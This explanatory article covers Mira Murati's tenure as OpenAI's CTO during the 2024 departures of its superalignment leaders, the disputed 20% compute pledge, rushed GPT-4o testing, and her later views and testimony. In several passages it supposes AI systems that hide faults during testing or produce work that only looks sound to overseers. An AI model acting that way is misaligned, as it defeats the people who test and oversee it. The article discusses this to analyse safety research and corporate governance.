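# Mira Murati as OpenAI's CTO during the 2024 safety-team departures

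## Murati's job and the departures of May 2024

Mira Murati was chief technology officer (CTO) of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, from 2022 until autumn 2024. In May 2024 the two leaders of its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, resigned within hours of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of them, Jan Leike, publicly accused the company of putting products ahead of safety. That same week journalists revealed that OpenAI's exit contracts forbade departing staff to criticise it. Murati was one of the executives in charge throughout, but how much of this was her doing is harder to establish. Accounts of her private decisions come largely from anonymous sources, and her sworn testimony, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, came only in 2026.

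Murati, a native of Albania, worked at Tesla before joining OpenAI in 2018, according to Brice (2024), in *OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati is stepping down*. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts that she became senior vice president of research, product and partnerships in 2020 and CTO in 2022, and led the development of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E. The Associated Press, in a 2023 interview that ran as SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*, described her as leading the research, product and safety teams. The board credited her with the same three functions that November, in an announcement published by OpenAI (2023). The people who built the products and the people who worked on making them safe therefore came under one executive. Murati also ran much of the company's day-to-day business, Fortune (2024) reported, citing the Wall Street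 Journal. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was above her, so she did not necessarily settle every dispute between the product and safety teams.

### The superalignment team and the 20% pledge

OpenAI announced the superalignment team on 5 July 2023. In AI research, alignment means making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. The main technique at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explained that this technique would fail for systems much smarter than people, because people could not reliably judge such systems' work. The company thought that such a system, a superintelligence, could arrive within the decade and could even lead to human extinction, and it admitted that it had no way of controlling one.

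Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Leike, its head of alignment, set out to solve the core technical problem in four years. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to help align its stronger successors. They would first need a way to train models on tasks too hard for people to grade, with other AI systems helping to grade them. They would also need automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. As a last check, they would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their methods caught them.

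All of this needed computing power, or compute, which comes from the specialised chips that train and run AI models. OpenAI therefore publicly promised the problem of aligning superintelligence "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The wording left OpenAI a good deal of leeway. The 20% was a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would shrink as a share of the total if the company kept buying chips. OpenAI gave no schedule for the four years. It also promised the compute to the problem rather than to the new team, which it called its "chief basic research bet", and it expected many other teams to contribute. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen unnamed sources who said the team never got anything close to the promised amount. If they are right, the leeway in the wording does little to excuse OpenAI.

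### November 2023

Four months after the pledge, OpenAI's board fired Altman. Its announcement of 17 November 2023 said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and named Murati interim chief executive. Sutskever, then a director, had voted for the firing. Murati held the post for two days, during which she tried to bring Altman back. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the streaming site Twitch, and Murati signed the staff letter that, as Fortune (2023) reported, called for the return of Altman and of Greg Brockman, the company's president. Altman was back five days after the firing. Accounts differ on what Murati had told the board beforehand. Brice mentions a report that she had warned it of "a race to the bottom on safety"; Meyer and Goldman (2024), in *Mira Murati's exit sets the stage for OpenAI's reinvention*, note that Murati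 denied a New York Times report that she had complained to the board about Altman's management. She testified in Musk's lawsuit in April 2026 that she had backed Altman's return because the firing had put the company at risk of falling apart, and she repeated the point at a Bloomberg conference that June, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). In the same testimony she acknowledged concerns about Altman's leadership. Helen Toner, a director at the time of the firing, testified that Murati had been watching which way the wind blew, without realising that she was the one who decided its direction.

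### 13 to 21 May 2024

By the spring of 2024, OpenAI had lost several safety researchers. William Saunders had left earlier that year, Daniel Kokotajlo had left in April, and the company had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, reportedly for leaking information.

On Monday 13 May (OpenAI, *Spring Update*, 2024), Murati presented GPT-4o, a new flagship model that worked with speech and images as well as text. VentureBeat reported that even free users would get it within weeks. On 14 May, Sutskever announced he was leaving after almost a decade. Within hours, Leike posted "I resigned". Jakub Pachocki took over as chief scientist.

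On Friday 17 May, Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on X. Some accounts treat the resignation and the explanation as one event, and Kahn dates the resignation to that Friday. That date cannot be right, because Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, quoted "I resigned" on the morning of Wednesday 15 May. Bloomberg reported the same Friday that OpenAI had dissolved the superalignment team and would fold its work into other research, according to Goldman and Kahn (2024) in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. About 25 people remained on the team, by Kahn's count, and the company told them that they would move to other groups. John Schulman, another cofounder, became scientific lead for alignment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves 'Superalignment Team,' Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*.

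There is a respectable case for breaking up such a team. Google and Meta had also broken up theirs, and Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) records the companies' argument that safety work belongs throughout a company rather than in a separate group. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to get safety work resources and a say in decisions. OpenAI's experience is awkward for both the critics and the company, because its dedicated team had a public pledge behind it and, by its members' account, was still short of resources. Kahn's sources thought the team had lacked an advocate with enough standing inside OpenAI since Sutskever stopped coming to work.

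Altman and Brockman answered Leike on Saturday 18 May, as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported. Their statement, reproduced in full in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, thanked Leike and defended the company's record. It said OpenAI had called early for international governance of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across most kinds of work), worked hard to release GPT-4 safely, and adopted a Preparedness Framework, a written procedure for rating and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. They conceded that the future would be harder than the past, and said they would accept later releases if safety work took longer. They did not mention Leike's complaint about compute, the 20% pledge or the end of the team. Murati's name was not on the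 statement, which they signed "Sam and Greg".

On Tuesday 21 May, during an international AI summit in Seoul, OpenAI (2024) published a safety update listing ten practices. Most were things the company said it already did, such as having more than 70 outside experts help assess GPT-4o, but it also said it would need to "introduce additional time for safety testing before major launches" as it moved to its next frontier model. It said that an internal advisory group made recommendations on releases, "company leadership" made the final decision, and the board oversaw it. OpenAI did not say which executives it meant by leadership.

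### Leike's criticism and Sutskever's farewell

*Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a running log on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the core of Leike's posts about his departure. Leike wrote that building machines smarter than people is "an inherently dangerous endeavor", and that OpenAI had taken on that responsibility for all of humanity. He therefore wanted the company to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, robustness against attack, alignment, confidentiality and the effects on society. He considered these problems hard and did not think OpenAI was on course to solve them. In the most famous phrase from the posts, he wrote that the company's safety culture and procedures had for years "taken a backseat to shiny products". His team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes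 struggled for compute. He had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for a long time before reaching a breaking point. He asked those who stayed to act with the gravitas the work called for and to change the culture themselves.

Leike's argument is about lead time. If the control problem takes years to solve while new capabilities arrive on a commercial schedule, a company that under-resources that research will reach dangerous systems before it knows how to control them. The argument does not depend on any released model being dangerous, so a good safety record for ChatGPT would not refute it. OpenAI had itself stated the premises ten months earlier, when it said that superintelligence might come within the decade, that nobody knew how to steer it, and that getting this right was critical to its mission. Leike had been running the research, so he was well placed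 to know what it lacked.

Leike's posts, however, contain no figures for outsiders to check, and a head of alignment can be expected to think that alignment deserves more. Five people familiar with the team's work did back his claims about compute, speaking anonymously to Kahn. Leike blamed "OpenAI leadership" and did not single out Murati. But research, product and safety all reported to her, so his complaint that products had crowded out safety was partly about how her organisation set its priorities.

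Sutskever left on different terms. In his farewell, reprinted in investingLive's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever is leaving the firm* (2024), he called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous". He said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" with Altman, Brockman and Murati leading the company and Pachocki leading its research. On its face, this was an endorsement of Murati by one of the superalignment team's two heads, on the day they both quit.

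Sutskever's praise should be discounted, and Leike's account is better evidence about the state of the team. Sutskever had not returned to work at OpenAI after Altman's reinstatement. Some reports had him still co-leading the team from a distance, but Kahn's sources said he had played no part in directing it since November. He had also voted six months earlier to fire Altman, one of the people he was now praising, and PYMNTS, summarising Bloomberg, reported that he left after disagreements with Altman over the pace of AI development. OpenAI's exit contracts also threatened the equity of former employees who criticised the company. Whatever the two men had signed, criticism could have put a lot of money at risk, and praise would not.

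OpenAI's executives feared that many more people would follow Sutskever out, according to a Wall Street Journal account that Benzinga summarised in September 2024. Murati and Brockman went to Sutskever's home with letters and cards from employees and urged him to come back, and Altman visited as well. Sutskever was considering it when Brockman told him that the offer no longer stood. This is press reporting of private conversations and should be read with caution, but it fits the motive that Murati later gave for her conduct in November 2023, which was also fear that the company would collapse. Sutskever later founded the company Safe Superintelligence, and Leike joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

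### The safety committee and Murati's resignation

On 28 May OpenAI (2024) announced that its board had formed a Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to review the company's safeguards before making recommendations to the full board. Murati was not a member. The directors Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman led the committee. The other five members were Pachocki, Schulman and the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security.

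Her absence is odd because six months earlier the previous board had described her as leading the company's safety functions. Oversight of safety may have moved away from the CTO, or the board may have wanted specialists, with Altman there to speak for management. The announcement does not explain the omission, which is weak evidence for either explanation. In September the committee became an independent body with the power to delay launches, led by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman left the committee at that point.

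Murati resigned on 25 September 2024, telling Altman in the morning and the public a few hours later. She said she wanted to "create the time and space to do my own exploration". She wrote that there is never an ideal time to leave a place one cherishes, but that this moment felt right. Altman added that she had wanted to go while OpenAI was "in an upswing". In her note, she thanked Altman and Brockman for trusting her to lead the technical organisation and made no complaint about safety. Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, announced their departures the same day; Altman said that the three had decided independently. OpenAI was then trying to raise $6.5 billion and preparing to loosen its nonprofit's control over the business. Meyer and Goldman suggested that investors would probably prefer leaders with no connection to the attempt to remove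 Altman. That is a fair guess about investors but little evidence of why Murati left. She later founded her own AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. On the day she resigned, Altman also announced a mission alignment team to promote OpenAI's stated aim that AGI should benefit all of humanity. The company disbanded that team too, in early 2026, and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

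## Murati's public defence of OpenAI's approach to safety

Murati answered the criticism within a month, at three events in four days. On 8 June 2024 she spoke at Dartmouth College, where she had studied engineering. On 10 June, according to Podnews' *Kara Swisher Launches AI Interview Series at Johns Hopkins University Bloomberg Center*, she was due on stage in Washington with the journalist Kara Swisher, who released the recording as a podcast on 13 June. On 11 June she took questions at a Fortune dinner in San Francisco.

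Swisher's interview matters most because she put Leike's charge about "shiny products" to Murati directly. Both transcripts of the episode, On With Kara Swisher's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati on ScarJo Controversy, Sam Altman & Disinfo Fears* (2024), are machine-made and don't label the speakers, so quotations need some care. In one, Murati first says of the alignment team that it "is done in charge of safety"; the other has "not in charge". "Not" must be right, because she went on to say that it was one safety team among several.

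### The reply to Leike

When Swisher described the superalignment team as the group "in charge of safety", Murati corrected her. She said it was a very important safety team, but OpenAI had others, and many people there worked on safety. She called Leike an "incredible researcher" and said they had worked together for three years and that she had a lot of respect for him. Someone, apparently Swisher, then remarked that Leike had left for a competitor. Murati did not question his motives. She said that OpenAI and the whole industry needed to "double down" on safety, security, preparedness and work with regulators, given the progress they expected, but she rejected the "speculation that maybe we've put product in front of safety".

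The correction was fair, because OpenAI did have separate heads of preparedness and safety systems, and Swisher's wording made it sound as if the company had closed its entire safety operation. But Leike had never said that. He had complained about the company's priorities and his own team's struggle for compute, and the existence of other teams doesn't address either complaint. "Speculation" is also an odd word for the account of someone who had run the research until the month before. On doubling down, Murati accepted that OpenAI had to do more, but she did not say what it would do or by when.

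Swisher asked why former colleagues would say such things. "I think you have to ask them", Murati replied, but she guessed that it was because many people think of safety as separate from capability, so that one has to advance ahead of the other. Two days earlier, at Dartmouth, she had explained why she thought this view was wrong.

### Are smarter systems easier to control?

About 200 people heard the Dartmouth talk, a conversation with Jeffrey Blackburn, a trustee of the college and former Amazon executive. *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024) reported that Murati expected AI to show PhD-level intelligence on specific tasks in the coming years, and smarter AI to be safer as well as more useful. She said that capabilities and safety were "actually not separate domains", and that it is "much easier to direct a smarter system" because one can tell it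 what not to do. AIM's *OpenAI Doesn't Need Safety Lessons from Ilya's Safe Superintelligence* quoted more of the same answer, in which she said that developers had to address safety, security and the effects on society alongside the technology, "in a deeply embedded way", rather than as an afterthought.

The point about embedding concerns how a company organises its work, and it fits OpenAI's decision to spread the superalignment staff among other groups, though Murati did not draw that connection. Most of her case rests on the point about intelligence, which has considerable merit for the systems of 2024. She gave Swisher an example from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. A developer tells a model to be helpful and also not to help anyone break the law, and a user asks for tips on shoplifting. The model ought to refuse, but it might interpret the instruction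 as a reason to offer advice on *preventing* shoplifting, and accidentally give a thief a list of methods. A model with a better grasp of language and of people is more likely to detect the problem.

Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, a severe critic of OpenAI who had worked on its superalignment team, accepted in Situational Awareness' *IIIc. Superalignment* that training on human feedback works very well for giving current systems rules such as "don't lie" or "follow the law". Murati's instruction to a smarter system is a rule of this kind. Aschenbrenner objected that human supervision fails with systems far smarter than us, as OpenAI itself had said when it set up the team. He compared the human supervisors to "first graders trying to supervise people with multiple doctorates".

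Murati's argument does not address this problem. To obey a prohibition, a system has to understand it and be disposed to comply, even when nobody can check. Greater intelligence helps with understanding, but it does not by itself make a system disposed to comply, and it makes checking harder. Suppose a company tells a very capable system to write software with no hidden weaknesses, and the system returns a million lines that no engineer there can follow. The system will have understood the instruction, but the company cannot tell whether it complied. If the system was trained on human approval, work that merely looked sound earned the same reward as work that was sound. The superalignment team was asking what to do in that position, and giving the system a prohibition does not answer that question.

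Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment, in an essay quoted in *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026). On this view, greater capability is one of the causes of the problem, because as machines become smarter they work with higher-level concepts and in settings increasingly unlike their training, where they can fail to apply the values they learned. Pachocki was writing two years after Murati, about much stronger models, and was not replying to her. But the essay is hard to reconcile with the idea that systems simply become easier to direct as they improve.

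Murati made two points to Swisher that amount to a better reply. She said OpenAI was working not only on aligning its current models but also on "the alignment of the models as they get more and more powerful", and that she wanted safety to become a "very empirical" discipline. Together they make a serious argument. Nobody in 2024 had a superintelligence to experiment on, so evidence about controlling one had to come from weaker systems that already existed. A laboratory that stopped building better models would therefore have less to learn from.

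The superalignment team would have agreed with much of this, because its own research was empirical. Two of its members, Colin Burns and Pavel Izmailov, presented experiments at an OpenAI forum event in which small models supervised larger and more capable ones. The small model stands in for a human overseer and the large one for a system smarter than its overseer, so researchers can study this future problem with existing models. Leike and Murati therefore agreed on the need for experiments but disagreed over whether OpenAI was giving them enough people, compute and time, which Murati did not address in her reply to Swisher. She called long-term alignment "a niche area of research" where a lot of the concern lay, and Swisher seems to have cut her off there. Murati may have meant "niche" as a neutral description of a small field, but OpenAI's 20% pledge had been meant to support that field.

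### Engineering and gradual release

Murati told Swisher that before OpenAI she had worked in the aerospace and car industries, where safety is so well established that people do not debate what it means. She wanted AI to move in the same direction. At OpenAI this meant operational discipline and work on products already in use, such as reducing harmful biases, countering disinformation and building classifiers (programs that sort or flag content). When Swisher quoted the line that whoever invents the ship invents the shipwreck, Murati disagreed. She said that all engineering carries risk, including the building of bridges and cities, and that engineers manage it responsibly.

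Swisher had already raised a problem with the comparison when she said that a carmaker that released products the way technology companies do would be "sued out of existence". Aircraft makers have to satisfy a regulator before they carry passengers, and they know a great deal about how aircraft fail. Murati was using the prestige of a mature discipline to defend a field that, as she said herself, was not yet mature.

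Murati offered iterative deployment as a substitute for certification. OpenAI releases a system to a small group, looks for unusual cases that cause trouble, and widens access once it is confident it can handle them. Two of its products were good examples. OpenAI had built Voice Engine, which can copy a voice from a 15-second recording, in 2022 and was still allowing only very limited access. Sora, its video generator, was available to some content creators and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults), and had no date for public release. Murati added that caution made commercial sense, since nobody wants a product that will "create a bunch of safety or reputational scandals".

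That incentive works best on failures that customers and journalists can see. A company has a strong business reason to stop its video generator from producing fake pornography of a film star, but a much weaker one to pay for research on systems that do not exist yet, which is where Leike said the shortage was. Gradual release is similarly limited, because it catches faults that show up early, in a form that testers recognise, while the damage is still small enough to repair. A system clever enough to hide its faults during testing could pass every stage.

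Murati also defended public access as a way to share responsibility. "This is our technology, so it's our responsibility how it's used", she said at Dartmouth, but she thought government, the media and the rest of society shared that responsibility and could only exercise it if companies gave them access and tools. She told Swisher that GPT-4o was free for the same reason, because people understand a technology's potential and limits far better once they have tried it. This is sensible, and ChatGPT probably did teach the public more about AI than any report could have. But using a chatbot gives nobody a say in when OpenAI launches the next model or how it divides its chips, so the company's leaders remained responsible for the decisions Leike complained about.

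Finally, Murati defended OpenAI by pointing to its record. When Swisher said many people thought OpenAI just wanted the money, Murati called this "overly cynical". She said the staff had joined for the mission and that "all you need to see is the track record". OpenAI, she said, had been first to deploy such systems and had taken great care over safety. The record she cited covers models that people could still supervise.

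### Concessions and unanswered questions

Murati told Swisher that anything as powerful as AI brings "the potential for some catastrophic risk". She said that current systems were already very capable of influencing what people believe. When Swisher asked what worried her most, she described people using AI to persuade others so strongly that they could control them, or steer a whole society, which she found "incredibly scary". But she thought the biggest risk was that people would misunderstand the technology's capabilities and dangers. She repeated this at the Fortune dinner the following evening. *OpenAI's Mira Murati fires back at Elon Musk* (Kopytoff, 2024) reports that she mainly defended OpenAI's new partnership with Apple at the dinner, which Musk had called "creepy spyware", and said that the company cared deeply about the safety of its products.

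In these scenarios people misuse AI or misjudge it. The superalignment team worked on a different danger, a system that pursues its own goals and that nobody can stop. Misuse was also the downside Murati mentioned when she discussed regulation at Dartmouth, where she said that OpenAI had been "advocating for more regulation on the frontier models", the most capable ones. According to AIM, she also said that OpenAI gave the government early access to new models. This was a real concession for an executive of a leading laboratory, although she did not back any particular law in the remarks that AIM and Golec reported.

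Swisher raised loss of control while they were discussing AGI, asking whether the worry was the moment when a system "decides what to do for itself". Murati seemed to agree that this mattered, but said that how AI affects society, and how quickly it spreads, was equally important. She did not discuss how anyone would keep control of such a system. She also neither confirmed nor denied an internal OpenAI roadmap that, by Swisher's account, predicted AGI by 2027, saying only that "extremely advanced systems" would arrive within a decade. The date matters to Leike's complaint because the superalignment team had given itself until mid-2027 to solve its problem, so if the roadmap was right, OpenAI had no time to spare.

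Murati did not fully answer two other questions. Swisher pointed out that Altman had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI while OpenAI kept releasing products. Murati defended the staff's motives, but well-meaning people can still move too fast. Swisher also asked about Leike and about why OpenAI needed stricter secrecy than other companies, and Murati responded only about Leike. Her silence on the 20% pledge proves little, because Swisher never asked about it.

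### The June 2026 interview

Two years later, when Murati was running Thinking Machines Lab, she gave her first major interview in about 18 months to Emily Chang of Bloomberg. In Bloomberg Live's *Thinking Machines' Murati on AI's Next Chapter* (2026), she repeated that the outcome is not predestined and that ChatGPT's most important effect was to let people find out for themselves what AI is. But she was more worried than before about AI advancing without people. She described one path for frontier AI as "very autonomous". She said this path was fast and autonomy was an important part of the technology, but developers had done too little to keep their systems close to human intentions.

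Her answer was to keep humans in the loop, though she disliked the phrase because it suggests a checkpoint where somebody signs off. CEOInterviews' *Mira Murati on human-AI collaboration* quotes her comparing the collaboration to a tandem bicycle, on which the stronger rider may pedal harder uphill while both keep their hands on the handlebars. Thinking Machines is trying to build this kind of collaboration with its "interaction models". Today's chatbots take in nothing new from the user while they are working. An interaction model processes sound, text and video continuously, in 200-millisecond slices, so a person can interrupt or correct it midway.

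Chang asked whether there would come a point when humans did not need to be in the loop. Murati thought the more durable path was to keep them there "for as long as we can", as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Mira Murati on AI safety*. Her answer was franker than any she gave in 2024, because it allowed that human involvement could end. But she still left open how people would recognise that a system was going wrong, which they must do for the ability to interrupt it to be useful.

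She had also begun to openly criticise how few people steer AI. She told Chang that the way companies build it is "just very concentrated", partly because developers once had to work in isolation, with no real-world experience to learn from. She said governance "should not hinge on one person", since even well-intentioned people misjudge consequences, and she wanted checks and balances. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* presented this as a criticism of the whole industry, including OpenAI. She had made a related complaint at the Fortune dinner in 2024, when she said OpenAI's old nonprofit board "didn't have accountability to anybody but themselves". That board had removed Altman, and she was satisfied with its more experienced replacement. By 2026 she also wanted limits on company leaders.

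Her remedy was to share knowledge and tools so that people could decide for themselves what works for them instead of relying on an authority's "stamp of approval". This is in tension with her earlier support for regulating frontier models. People can judge whether an AI system is useful to them, but they are badly placed to judge a catastrophic risk that falls mostly on others, which is the usual reason for having a regulator.

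In July 2026, Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, published *The Future Worth Building Is Human* under its own name rather than hers. *The Future Worth Building Is Human* objects that developers train most AI "in a handful of places" and then freeze it, and it promises tools with which people can retrain models for their own purposes. In 2024 Murati had described OpenAI as keeping control of its models and widening access step by step. Retraining tools give many more people control over a model's values, but they also let people remove its safeguards for harmful purposes. The statement also says that AI should learn when to act alone and when to ask for human oversight, which it calls a technical challenge. This is hard because people would be trusting the system's own judgement about when it needs watching.

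## Computing power, launch testing and Murati's decisions

In June 2024 Murati defended OpenAI in general terms, but the complaints against the company were specific. Leike had said his team was short of computing power, and journalists later heard that safety staff had too little time to test new models. Unnamed sources say Murati helped turn down the superalignment team's requests for chips and refused testers more time before the launch of GPT-4o. Her sworn testimony concerns an earlier model, in 2023, and is more favorable to her.

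### Who got the chips

OpenAI allocated its computing power in a budget it reassessed every quarter. Researchers who started a new project between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity on the company's chips. According to the half-dozen unnamed people who spoke to Kahn in May 2024, the superalignment team had to rely on this ordinary system. The team's budget was far below the promised 20%, and executives routinely refused its requests for flex compute.

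Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team that its requests for chips had been refused, but the sources said that Murati and others were involved in the decisions. Murati, McGrew and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Murati's involvement could mean that she made the decisions herself, approved McGrew's, or applied a limit that Altman had set. In any of these cases, she would have known that the company was refusing chips to a team with a public claim to them.

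Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. If that is right, the loss of Sutskever's influence does not fully explain the shortage, and OpenAI was falling short almost as soon as it made the promise. The team still published its experiments with small supervising models in December 2023, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

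In an April 2026 New Yorker article, quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI #16*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its share of the company's compute at only 1–2%. A researcher on the team added that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips", so the percentage may overstate the computing power the team had. The researchers believed that the company was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this.

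Farrow and Marantz also made the most damaging claim about Murati's own role. They wrote that when Leike complained to her, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. They did not attribute the claim. Leike spoke to them on the record and is the obvious source, so it may rest only on his memory of a private argument.

If the account is accurate, OpenAI's conduct is hard to excuse. Murati was already CTO when the company made the pledge, and few people were better placed to know how much computing power it had. If she thought the promise unrealistic in July 2023, OpenAI had announced something its own technology chief did not believe in. If she came to that view later, the company should have withdrawn the promise publicly, and it did not. A kinder reading of Murati herself is that she was being frank with Leike about a promise other people had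 made. Farrow and Marantz describe Altman as the one who argued for an in-house team in the spring of 2023. Leike told them it had been "a pretty effective retention tool", which suggests that some researchers stayed at OpenAI because of it.

### What 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with the bulk of the commitment in the fourth.

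These readings are very far apart. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units of computing power a year, and that the company later bought more chips and used 300 units a year. The team's entitlement would then look like this:

| Reading of the pledge | Units owed each year | Share of the July 2023 total (100) | Share of the later total (300) |
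|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20% | 6.7% |
| 20% in all, spread evenly | 5 | 5% | 1.7% |
| 20% in all, mostly in year four | 2 for three years, then 14 | 2%, then 14% | 0.7%, then 4.7% |

The New Yorker's 1–2% is a share of "the company's compute", which could mean the chips OpenAI had in July 2023 or the larger stock it had later. If it means the July 2023 stock of 100 units, the share is 1 to 2 units a year, which is enough only if OpenAI planned to deliver nearly all of the pledged compute at the end. If it means a later stock of 300 units, the share is 3 to 6 units a year, and OpenAI could say it was delivering the promised 5 units a year. The figure therefore does not prove by itself that OpenAI broke its pledge, although it sounds like a tenth of the pledged amount or less.

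Kahn's sources avoided part of this problem by comparing what the team received with the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023, so the company's later growth could not have shrunk the percentage. They still said the team never got close to 20%. According to the source, nobody had told the team of a schedule under which only 5% was due in the first year, and if OpenAI had been meeting such a schedule, Murati could have told Leike so. Instead, she reportedly answered that the commitment had never been realistic, which makes sense only if OpenAI was not keeping it.

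OpenAI's best defence is that everyone there was fighting over chips. Wojciech Zaremba, a cofounder, wrote after Murati resigned that he and Barret Zoph had had "a fierce conflict about compute for what later became o1", one of the company's most important models. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, quoted the post but did not learn the details of the conflict. If even that project had to fight for compute, refusing a safety team's request does not prove contempt for safety. But OpenAI had publicly promised the superalignment effort a share of its compute, potentially worth more than a billion dollars by the New Yorker's estimate. Companies reserve a share in advance so that a team does not have to argue for it repeatedly.

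### Nine days to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. It chose the date to draw attention away from Google, according to current and former employees and others who spoke anonymously to Kahn and colleagues. One source said that safety staff had only nine days to assess the model and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. The Washington Post had earlier reported that the testing took about a week.

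The source who gave the nine-day figure also said that the safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time, and that she told them the launch date could not change. The account is specific but comes from one anonymous person. It is the clearest reported case of her putting a launch date ahead of a request from safety staff.

At other times, according to the same report, Murati overrode the commercial teams to delay a model when safety staff needed longer. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that she had repeatedly held back products, including search and voice features, because she thought they were not ready. She may have meant that they were unreliable rather than unsafe, but these reports suggest that she did not care only about shipping. They also show that she could delay a launch when she wanted to. The reporting does not establish whether she chose not to do so in May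 2024 or was acting on a decision by Altman.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o before it had finished and verified all of its safety tests, although the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe to release. Later, an OpenAI safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the company's threshold for persuasion, a model's ability to change people's views or get them to act. OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed a "high" or "critical" risk in any category. It had rated GPT-4o "medium", but the researcher told colleagues that the model might be "high".

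OpenAI rejected this account and said the timing of its model releases depended only on its own safety and readiness processes. It blamed the higher persuasion ratings on a flaw in the later tests and said hundreds of millions of people had since used GPT-4o safely. In the GPT-4o system card, its public report on the model's testing, published in August 2024, OpenAI rated persuasion as medium.

The company may well be right about the flawed tests, but it ran them after the launch, too late to affect the decision to launch. The number of users is also poor evidence about persuasion in particular, because people whom a chatbot has talked into a false belief do not usually notice, let alone complain.

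### The argument over o1

Eight days after launching GPT-4o, OpenAI said it would need more time for safety testing before major launches. On 12 September it released preview and smaller "mini" versions of o1, a model better than its predecessors at reasoning and mathematics. According to Kahn and colleagues, much the same argument broke out again.

One source said that many of the teams under Murati were convinced o1 was not ready, and that some staff thought it too inconsistent and not safe enough to release. Altman wanted it out almost as soon as it had finished training, largely to show investors in the current funding round that OpenAI was still ahead. OpenAI released it despite the objections. The post-training team, which adjusts a trained model to make it more helpful and safer, normally finishes before a launch, but it was still refining o1 when the story appeared on 1 October.

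OpenAI answered with a statement from two members of its board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and former US National Security Agency director Paul Nakasone. They said that OpenAI had released o1 safely, with rigorous evaluations and safeguards. Unlike the critics, they gave their names, but they were defending a release that their own committee was supposed to oversee.

Murati's position on o1 is less clear than her position on GPT-4o. The sources described her as often stuck between the technical teams she ran and the commercial teams eager to release products, and most of the people who objected to o1 worked under her. She resigned 13 days after the launch. Her spokesperson denied that the rush to release models or management problems had played a part, and said she had felt it was the right time to leave after some "big wins".

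### The deployment safety board

On 6 May 2026, the federal court in Oakland, California, heard Murati's recorded testimony in Musk's lawsuit. Part of it concerned OpenAI's internal deployment safety board, which reviewed new models before release. Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need the board's review. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that she had checked the claim with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer. She then made sure the board reviewed the model.

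The model was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had described the same episode, under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", in a 52-page memo that he sent to OpenAI's independent directors before they fired Altman in November 2023. Musk's and OpenAI's lawyers questioned him about the memo in October 2025, and a LessWrong user posted the transcript as *ilya sutskever deposition transcript*. The Wall Street Journal also reported the episode in March 2025, adding that the company's head lawyer denied having said what Altman claimed. thezvi summarises that article in *OpenAI #12*.

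Much of the evidence in the three accounts may come from Murati, which would make them weaker corroboration than they appear. Sutskever testified that all the screenshots in that part of the memo came from her and that he had never spoken to Kwon about the matter. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board or whether Altman had opposed a review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati knew first-hand what Altman had told her, but she was relying on Kwon for what the lawyers had advised.

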